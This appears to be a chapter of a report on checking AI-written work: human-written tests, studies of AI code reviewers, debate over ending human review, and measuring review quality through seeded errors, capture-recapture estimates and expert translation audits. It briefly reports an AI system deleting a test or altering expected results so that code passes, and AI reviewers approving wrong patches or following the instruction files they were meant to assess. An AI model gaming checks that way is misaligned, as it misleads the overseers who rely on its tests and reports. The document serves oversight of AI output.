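Someone who knows the request should personally write the few example tests that settle its open questions. For the bill, these tests would split 100 among 3 people, 101 among 3 people, and an amount among zero people, which the function should refuse with a clear message. In other code, a person should write the tests that check who is not allowed to do something and what happens at the exact point where a rule changes, such as the 50 euros at which delivery becomes free. They should take the expected results from the request, not from the program's output.

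A person should read the parts of tests and proofs that define what counts as correct: the expected values, the rules in property-based tests, the range of inputs the generator covers, and the statement of any theorem. These parts are usually short. An AI system can write the rest, and human review matters much less for the generated inputs, the test setup code and the steps of a checked proof.

The reviewer should also read every change to an existing test. If an AI system has deleted a test, or changed an expected result from 34, 33 and 33 to 33, 33 and 33, the new code may pass only because of that edit. In code that handles money or permissions, it's also worth checking the surviving mutants and asking for a test for each one that would harm a user.

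## Adding an AI reviewer to code review

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on it. The best ones now find most of the bugs in a public test of open-source code, but they often approve wrong changes and raise very few of the concerns that people have about written instructions. One controlled experiment suggests that developers who see the AI's comments first add little of importance. It is therefore safer for a person to review risky changes before seeing the AI's comments, although no experiment described here compared the two orders directly.

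### Where the AI's comments come in

A team can show the AI's comments to a human reviewer before they read the change or after they finish reviewing it. It can also let the AI approve some changes alone and have a person review the rest. Alternatively, it can send the comments to the developer before any reviewer sees the change, or show them only when a reviewer asks.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two of these arrangements at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Developers mostly preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one they had to ask questions, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was. Their preference doesn't show which arrangement finds more bugs.

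### What happens when developers see the comments first

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to wrong logic. One program, for example, used base 8 instead of base 16 to produce hexadecimal numbers.

Developers did 24 reviews without AI comments, 24 starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and 24 starting from a complete review that covered every planted issue. The researchers had prepared the complete review themselves but told developers that it was AI-generated.

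| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, average | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers reported more issues when they had ChatGPT's review, but they found no more of the issues planted in the code. ChatGPT had already listed 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers added very few to that list. The other issues ChatGPT listed tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT found averaged 1.6.

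Developers also focused on the places the AI comments flagged. On average, developers given ChatGPT's list kept 7.1 of its 8.8 issues and added 4.7 of their own, while those without a list reported 7.7. Some of those 7.7 were probably on ChatGPT's list too, so the drop from 7.7 to 4.7 overstates how much the list reduced attention to other issues. But developers without a list also commented, as a group, on a wider range of lines. If two colleagues start from the same AI review, the second is less likely to find something the first missed.

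The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign that AI comments save time, but doesn't establish that they add time either. Even the complete review didn't make developers faster, probably because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. This result matters more today than the one for GPT-4, since current AI reviewers are closer to the complete review.

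The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on serious issues. The published estimate is consistent with ChatGPT's list halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. The developers also reviewed whole programs of at most 528 lines rather than changes to a large project.

In an earlier experiment, which Fregnan and colleagues summarise, reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook other types of bug. This gives less reason to worry about order. However, those reviewers saw only one comment, and a list of nine can look like a finished review.

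Evidence from workplaces doesn't show a time saving either. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied the appliance maker Beko, where the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an AI reviewer. The trend varied between projects, and other changes at the company may have contributed. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as implemented. On GitHub, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that only 0.9–19.2% of valid AI comments led to changes, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. Beko had told developers to record what they did with each comment, which may have made them take the comments more seriously.

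### Finding bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, caught more planted bugs than paid contractors who took a median of 50 minutes per task. The model raised more trivial points and reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its comments reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, much like the developers who started from ChatGPT's review.

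Current models are far stronger. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people had found and fixed, half before the merge and half afterwards. The AI reviewers could explore the whole project, but nobody told them there was a bug.

Claude Opus 5 described the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7% of cases. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they caught only later.

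The benchmark also gives 50% for human reviewers and 82.1% for human reviewers and Opus 5 together, but both figures follow from its design. Human reviewers had caught all the bugs in one half of the benchmark and none in the other. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the second half, which raises the total to 82.1%. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet, so the real human rate is probably lower. It also doesn't count false alarms, although a developer would have to check the roughly six comments Opus 5 wrote per review.

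AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running tests.

Across six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in 56.2%. Only about 8% of their steps ran any code.

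### Accepting or rejecting a patch

Shen and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer can decide if a patch is good enough to merge. In November 2026 they had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, all of which had passed the original benchmark tests, though the researchers considered 55 of them wrong. They ran each model at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

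Opus 5.5, the largest of the three models, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 accepted between 49% and 78% of them. Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, about one in eleven of the patches Opus accepts at high effort would still be wrong.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model identified the defect in its comments. The instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so the models may have treated these defects as too minor to justify rejection. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the models being tested, classified the comments, and no person checked their classifications.

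A company that looks only at the verdict misses defects named in the comments. Across all settings, the models rejected 205 of 495 wrong patches (41%). If a person had also read the comments on accepted patches and acted on every defect they named, the total would have risen to 316 (64%).

### Reviewing instructions for AI agents

Many projects now contain files, such as AGENTS.md, with instructions for AI agents working on the code, like which command runs the tests or which folder not to change. A careless line can affect everything an agent does in the project, and neither a compiler nor an ordinary test will catch it.

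In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files in pull requests. They had three AI reviewers examine the same changes with access to the full project. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together, the three tools raised 6.9%.

People often said that something was missing or that a rule wasn't worth having. One reviewer objected that a passage "just lists dependencies". The AI reviewers raised only one of 146 concerns about low-value content, and none of 38 concerns about files or commands that didn't exist.

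These percentages may understate how good the AI reviewers are. They received credit only for raising the same concern as a particular person, and a second person would also have raised different ones. Without knowing how often two people raise the same concern, it's hard to say how low 3.9% is. But most of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed were worth raising, since the developers who wrote the changes later acted on 71% of those whose outcome was known.

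### Why the results differ so much

| Task | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find a known bug (Yang and colleagues) | One of the first five comments describes it | 71.9% for the best model |
| Reject a wrong patch (Shen and colleagues) | The verdict is a rejection | 22–55% |
| Raise a person's concern about instructions (Yang, He and Zhou) | A comment makes the same point | 1.3–3.9% |

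Differences between models explain little of the range of results. GPT-5.5 found about 56% of the bugs in the open-source benchmark, but Codex running the same model raised 1.3% of the concerns about instruction files. Although the effort setting and the software around the model also differed, a gap that large must come mainly from the task and the scoring.

A bug in code usually contradicts something the reviewer can check, such as another function or the result of running the code. But whether an instruction is worth having depends on what the project's developers want, which they may never have written down.

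A reviewer who finds a fault in a patch also has to decide whether it matters enough to reject the patch. At medium and high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 1 of the 6 wrong Django patches that failed a clear requirement and 17 of the 32 that failed a test the request didn't seem to call for. Some of the acceptances counted as mistakes may therefore have been reasonable.

### The case for ending human review

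*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human inspection because they can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team at lower cost and without tiring. In its view, having people review everything that AI writes won't work, because they can't keep up and will approve code that looks right and passes its tests. An independent agent would review the code, and people would step in when the agent is uncertain, for high-risk changes and new architecture, and where the law requires a named person to be responsible.

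The argument about volume is strong, and a tired reviewer's approval of a long pull request provides little assurance. The evidence for the proposed replacement is weaker. Monperrus relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, although maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed its tests. A team also can't count on an AI reviewer to ask for help, since 106 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong Django patch raised no concern.

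Monperrus suggests having several agents review each change, so that one catches what another misses. In the October benchmark, one model found about 57% of the bugs. Combining its reviews with those of two other models raised that to 60%, at roughly three and a half times the cost. The three models apparently missed many of the same bugs.

One reply to Monperrus is that an AI reviewer can check a change against its description, but the description may be wrong. In one benchmark task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request both described what it was supposed to do. People ask for reasons more often than AI reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 31% of human comments on human-written code, and 17% of those on AI-written code, aimed at understanding the change. A reviewer who asks why a line was removed may learn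 that nobody meant to remove it.

Another reply is that somebody has to answer for the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 59.5% of the respondents who described how their reviewing had changed mentioned demands such as a human explanation or a clear human owner. This supports naming an owner for every change. The owner needs to understand the change well enough to repair it when it fails, but doesn't necessarily have to inspect every line.

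AI reviewers also leave some subjects largely to people. In the October benchmark, people were better at catching maintainability problems, while the AI was better at catching severe bugs. Monperrus replies that teams should settle architecture in design documents before anyone opens a pull request. But in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of surveyed developers agreed that authors now discuss design less before submitting a change, and 15% disagreed, so code review may be the first time a second person considers the design.

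Crosley argues in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* that agents have replaced the person who reads line by line for defects, but that a team still needs the review. This view fits the evidence for open-source code better than the evidence for large private projects, where AI reviewers found fewer bugs.

### Who should read first

A person who reads before seeing the AI's comments can find problems in places that the AI didn't mention. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working alone found half of the planted issues, and ChatGPT's reviews contained 42%. If they had missed issues independently, combining their separate reviews would have found about 71%:

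1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 0.71

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found only 50% of the issues. The actual gain from reading the code before the AI's review would be smaller, because people and AI tend to miss some of the same issues. The researchers recommend this order but didn't test it. The 82.1% in the October benchmark is also only indirect support, since it adds up separate reviews and assumes that people would act on every correct comment.

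Showing the AI's comments first could save time if the reviewer only checked those comments, but the reviewer would then find little that the AI had missed. Developers at WirelessCar liked having the AI's review upfront, but neither the controlled experiment nor the Beko study found that AI comments made reviewing faster.

For changes to payments, permissions or instruction files, a team should hide the AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted their own. An AI reviewer may load an instruction file as its own instructions, and in several cases Yang, He and Zhou found the AI following the rules it was supposed to assess.

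For routine changes, the AI's comments can go to the developer first. The developer fixes the real problems, and a colleague then reads the corrected code without seeing the comments, which avoids steering the colleague towards particular lines. Nobody seems to have tested whether this process improves the result. Some of the developers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* already run an AI review before the human one so that people can concentrate on design.

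Letting the AI approve a change alone makes sense only where a mistake would do little harm. Yang and colleagues would limit it to small changes with minor consequences. The decision also depends on the team. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users has different problems from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

Even then, a person should review any change if an AI comment describes a specific functional problem, even if the AI approves it. In the Django experiment, this rule would have caught 163 of the 290 wrongly accepted patches. It would also have flagged some correct patches, but the researchers didn't count how many, so a team should try the rule on its own pull requests before relying on it.

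## Measuring whether the review worked

A reviewer who returns a translation with two corrections may have had an almost perfect draft, or may have missed most of its errors. A company can't tell which from the number of corrections. It needs information from outside the review, such as errors it planted in the draft or a second person's findings.

Some software companies compare the number of defects found in each review with their historical average. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes this practice for inspections, which are formal reviews of code or design documents. An unusually high number suggests a poor document, and an unusually low number suggests a poor inspection. But the comparison works only if documents start out with similar numbers of defects. After a switch to a better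 AI system, reviewers will normally find fewer defects, so careful reviews would look poor against the old average. Requiring a minimum number of findings also tempts reviewers to stop once they reach it.

Asking reviewers what share of the defects they found may work better than expected. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' estimates of this share had a median error of zero, although large errors in both directions could produce the same median.

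### Seeded errors

The highlighting experiments used seeded errors to compare conditions, but a company can also use seeded errors to audit its ordinary reviews. The idea goes back at least to 1972, when Mills proposed it for software testing.

Suppose a reviewer finds 26 of 40 seeded errors, a detection rate of 65%, and also finds 13 real errors. If the reviewer detects real errors at the same rate, there were 20, and 7 remain. With only 40 seeds, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 50% to 78%.

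| Detection rate | Real errors found | Real errors present | Real errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| 65% | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| 78% | 13 | 17 | 4 |

The true range is somewhat wider, because the reviewer may also have been lucky or unlucky with the real errors.

The calculation assumes that the seeds are as hard to find as the real errors. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that seeded software defects are much easier to find. If this reviewer finds 65% of the seeds but only 40% of the real errors, about 20 real errors remain instead of 7.

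Errors that people once made by accident are probably the most realistic seeds. Briand and colleagues used documents from experiments at NASA, where researchers had put back defects that the documents' writers had made or that developers had discovered later. A translation company could collect errors that clients found in finished work and reuse them in similar texts. Even these seeds may be a little too easy to find, since somebody eventually noticed them.

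The number of seeds per job matters too. Forty seeds in a contract with 20 real errors would triple the number of errors, and the reviewer would soon suspect a test. One or two seeds in each of thirty jobs would be less likely to raise suspicion. They would also provide more information, because a reviewer who is tired one day may miss several errors in the same document.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a test of AI code review with planted defects, shows how accounting for repeated runs on the same cases can change a conclusion. One result looked statistically significant when the researchers treated the runs as independent (p = 0.017), but not when they accounted for the grouping of runs by case (p = 0.0625).

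In code review, someone also has to decide whether a comment such as "this looks fragile" refers to the seeded fault. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used AI judges for this and gave them descriptions of the real defects and six sham ones per document. Any match with a sham defect showed that the judges were giving credit too easily. A company could test its own scorers the same way.

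### Removing the seeds and treating reviewers fairly

The testing company QATestLab warns in *What Is Software Bug Seeding?* that testers often forget to remove seeded bugs. It advises putting them only in separate branches, which are copies of the code, and checking twice before release that they are gone. A translation company should seed a copy of the file, keep a list of every change, and disconnect the copy from the client's translation memory, because the software may otherwise store a missed seed as an approved translation. After the review, someone transfers the reviewer's corrections, except fixes to seeded errors, to the clean file, which goes to the client.

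Reviewers should know that some jobs contain seeded errors, but not which ones, and the company should pay for the extra time. The announcement may make them read more carefully and so raise the measured detection rate above its level before the audit, which is welcome if it lasts.

Forty seeded errors are also too few to rank reviewers. If one reviewer finds 26 and another 32, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it shouldn't affect anyone's pay. Much larger gaps are worth investigating. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) planted false error marks in translations that professional translators were checking for Google. The median English–German checker left 13.5% of the false marks unchanged, but one left 78.8%. The researchers excluded the document with false marks from their other analyses, and a company should likewise exclude seeded errors from its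 quality statistics.

### Two independent reviewers

Two people can also review the same version separately, without seeing each other's findings. The number of errors that both find gives an estimate of the total:

errors present = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Suppose two reviewers each find 10 errors, and 8 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 12.5. Together the reviewers found 12 different errors, so about half an error remains. If only 4 errors were the same, the estimated total would be 25, of which the two found 16, leaving 9.

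Biologists call this capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch have marks. In a review, the first reviewer's findings serve as the marked animals, so nobody has to plant errors.

The estimate is too low when some errors are much easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the same easy ones. The text in the first example could have contained 10 easy errors and 10 hard ones. Each reviewer found 9 easy errors and 1 hard one, and the 8 they had in common were all easy. The formula still estimates 12.5 errors in total, with half an error left to find, but 8 hard errors remain.

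El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this problem in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999), using 30 defects and two strong inspectors. The median estimate was 30% too low when a third of the defects were very hard to find, and 57% too low when two thirds were. This is discouraging for good machine output, where many of the remaining errors are hard to find.

Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to use capture–recapture in software inspection, in the early 1990s. Their estimates agreed with the inspectors' intuition, but nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues knew the true number for the NASA documents, which software professionals had inspected. They found that with two inspectors, the formula's median estimate was 45% too low, and they consider all the versions they tested too inaccurate with fewer than four. For four or more, they recommend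 a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had inspectors look for grammar and spelling mistakes in a text, a task closer to reviewing translation. Their estimates were also too low, and they proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

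An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that wants inspections to find at least 57% of the defects. Its inspectors find 20 of 30, or 67%. An estimate of 24 defects would make that look like 83%, but the document passes either way. In their simulations, a slightly corrected formula led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one:

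errors present = (errors found by the first + 1) × (errors found by the second + 1) ÷ (errors found by both + 1) − 1

This version also gives an answer when the reviewers have no findings in common. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, likewise found the estimates useful for deciding whether to do a second inspection, although they were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

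The estimate from a single round with two reviewers is therefore best treated as a minimum. If it is high, another review is probably worthwhile, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few errors remain. Two AI reviewers would be a particularly poor pair, since different models seem to miss many of the same bugs.

Once people are using a program, their bug reports help estimate the chance that the next bug a user meets will be one nobody has met before. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of bugs that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters. This estimate errs on the high side. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3%, and the true figure was 27.7%. This method won't help much with translations, because readers seldom notice a fluent mistranslation.

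### An expert audit

The most direct check is to have an expert compare a sample of finished work with the source. Picinini and Ueffing (2017), in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, did this at eBay to find out how many machine errors a post-editor had accepted. Microsoft's statistical system had translated 713 segments of English product descriptions (14,986 words) into Portuguese, and one person had post-edited them. Another language expert then carefully corrected the result to create a reference version.

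Picinini and Ueffing examined every difference between the post-edited text and the reference, and counted the errors from the machine draft that the post-editor had left in. They tried to exclude segments the post-editor had skipped or rushed through, to count only errors the post-editor had read and accepted. That left 270 errors, or 18 per 1,000 words. In their experience, a high-quality translation has no more than 2 per 1,000.

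| Type of accepted error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation without a clear cause | 56 | "neck pain" became "throat pain" |
| Wrong sense of an ambiguous word | 54 | the "bar", meaning lawyers, became a place to drink |
| Modifier attached to the wrong words | 22 | only the musicians were veterans, not the DJs |
| Omission | 16 | "card" was missing from "card printers" |
| Untranslated word | 15 | "adaptogen" stayed in English |
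| Expression translated word by word | 14 | idioms and phrasal verbs such as "cut short" |

The first two types made up 41% of the total. Many of these errors would be hard to notice without checking the English. The post-editor also made slightly fewer edits in segments with accepted errors, about 21 per 100 words compared with 26 elsewhere.

The audit shows that many machine errors survived post-editing, but the share that the post-editor missed is unknown because nobody counted the errors in the original draft. The audit also leaves out errors that the post-editor tried to correct and got wrong. The results depend on one post-editor and one expert, and the translation system is long out of date. When Picinini and Ueffing ran the 22 segments with misplaced modifiers through Microsoft's newer neural system, it got 10 of them right.

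Auditors miss errors too. In the Google study, professionals who checked another professional's error marks deleted 21–25% of them and added new ones equal to 55–59% of the original number. Translators who rechecked their own marks still added new ones equal to 30–41%. Some additions may reflect differences of opinion, but a single audit probably undercounts errors.

Companies often convert the errors into a score. *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) describes the one used by the translation company Translated, with data from more than 74,000 reviewed jobs:

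score = 1,000 × (minor errors + 2 × major errors) ÷ words in the source

A 2,000-word text with 4 minor and 3 major errors scores 5. A text of the same length with 10 more minor errors would get the same score if a less attentive auditor missed those 10, so a company should compare scores only if it knows how thorough the auditors were.

In April 2019, the quality officer of the European Commission's Slovene translation department checked a sample for a different purpose, taking two pages from each of ten finished translations. Arnejšek and Unk (2020), in *Multidimensional assessment of the eTranslation output for English–Slovene*, report that the officer compared the raw machine output with the final human version and marked the differences that were errors. All ten samples received the lowest grade on the scale used for freelance translators. The check also found punctuation problems that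 translators had never reported, which is a good reason not to rely on their reports alone.

This comparison suited the department's aim of assessing the machine, but it can't show whether the review worked. If a translator had accepted a machine error, both versions contained it and the officer saw no difference. To measure the review, the officer would have had to compare the final version with the English source. Even then, it would have been hard to tell which errors came from the machine, because the files don't record when a translator uses machine output only for typing suggestions or to look up phrases.

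### Signs in the work records

Software can record how people review at almost no cost. To find skipped segments, Picinini and Ueffing calculated how much the post-editor had changed each segment and plotted a running average over the latest 30 segments. The chart had two low points, around segments 221 and 441. When they checked the text, they found segments that the post-editor hadn't properly edited only at the second. A chart of the share of unchanged segments also pointed to the area around segment 441.

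So one of the two warnings was false even though the draft needed a lot of editing. With a better draft, long stretches without edits are normal, and the chart looks the same whether the post-editor is reading carefully or has stopped reading. The chart also makes a post-editor look diligent for making many needless changes.

Time per word is similarly ambiguous. A very short time shows that the reviewer hasn't read both texts. But a reviewer who knows the subject may need little more than the reading time to check a clean draft, and a recorded hour may include a long phone call.

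A company can track the share of code changes that reviewers approve without comment. A high share is as ambiguous as a high share of pull requests merged without revision, and comments may also be missing because colleagues discussed the changes in person. No one seems to have published a test of either reviewing time or uncommented approvals against a known number of errors.

These signs are most useful for deciding where to look more closely. An auditor should check the suspicious passages as well as a random sample. Setting targets for these signs would make them worthless, because reviewers can easily leave a file open for longer or write "looks good" under every change.

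### Larger samples for rarer errors

A small sample gives a rough estimate even when errors are common. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) calculates that if 5% of items are wrong, the margin of error is ±4 percentage points for a sample of 100 and ±2.75 for a sample of 200. The translation company Logrus Global recommends sampling at least 100 sentences. But if one sentence in a hundred has an error, more than a third of 100-sentence samples will contain no errors. Auditors may also be more lenient with small samples. Pantcheva reports in *Rethinking LQE Metrics* that reviewers were less sensitive to errors in shorter texts.

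When an auditor finds no errors, a simple rule gives the number of words needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a chosen limit:

words to check = 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

For a limit of 1 error per 1,000 words, the auditor has to check 3,000 words without finding any errors. For a limit of 1 error per 10,000 words, the auditor has to check 30,000 words, which takes about 26 hours at the pace of Robert's revisers. If the auditor finds only half of the errors present, the sample has to be twice as large.

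The rule assumes that errors occur independently. By this rule, *We Fixed the Scorer First* could have reported an error rate of at most 2.1% after finding no errors. The paper does not treat that as a real upper limit because the claims it checked came in groups from the same cases. Translation errors also come in groups, since one misunderstood term can cause ten errors in one manual and none in the next. An auditor with time for 3,000 words will therefore learn more from short passages in thirty jobs than from one long document.
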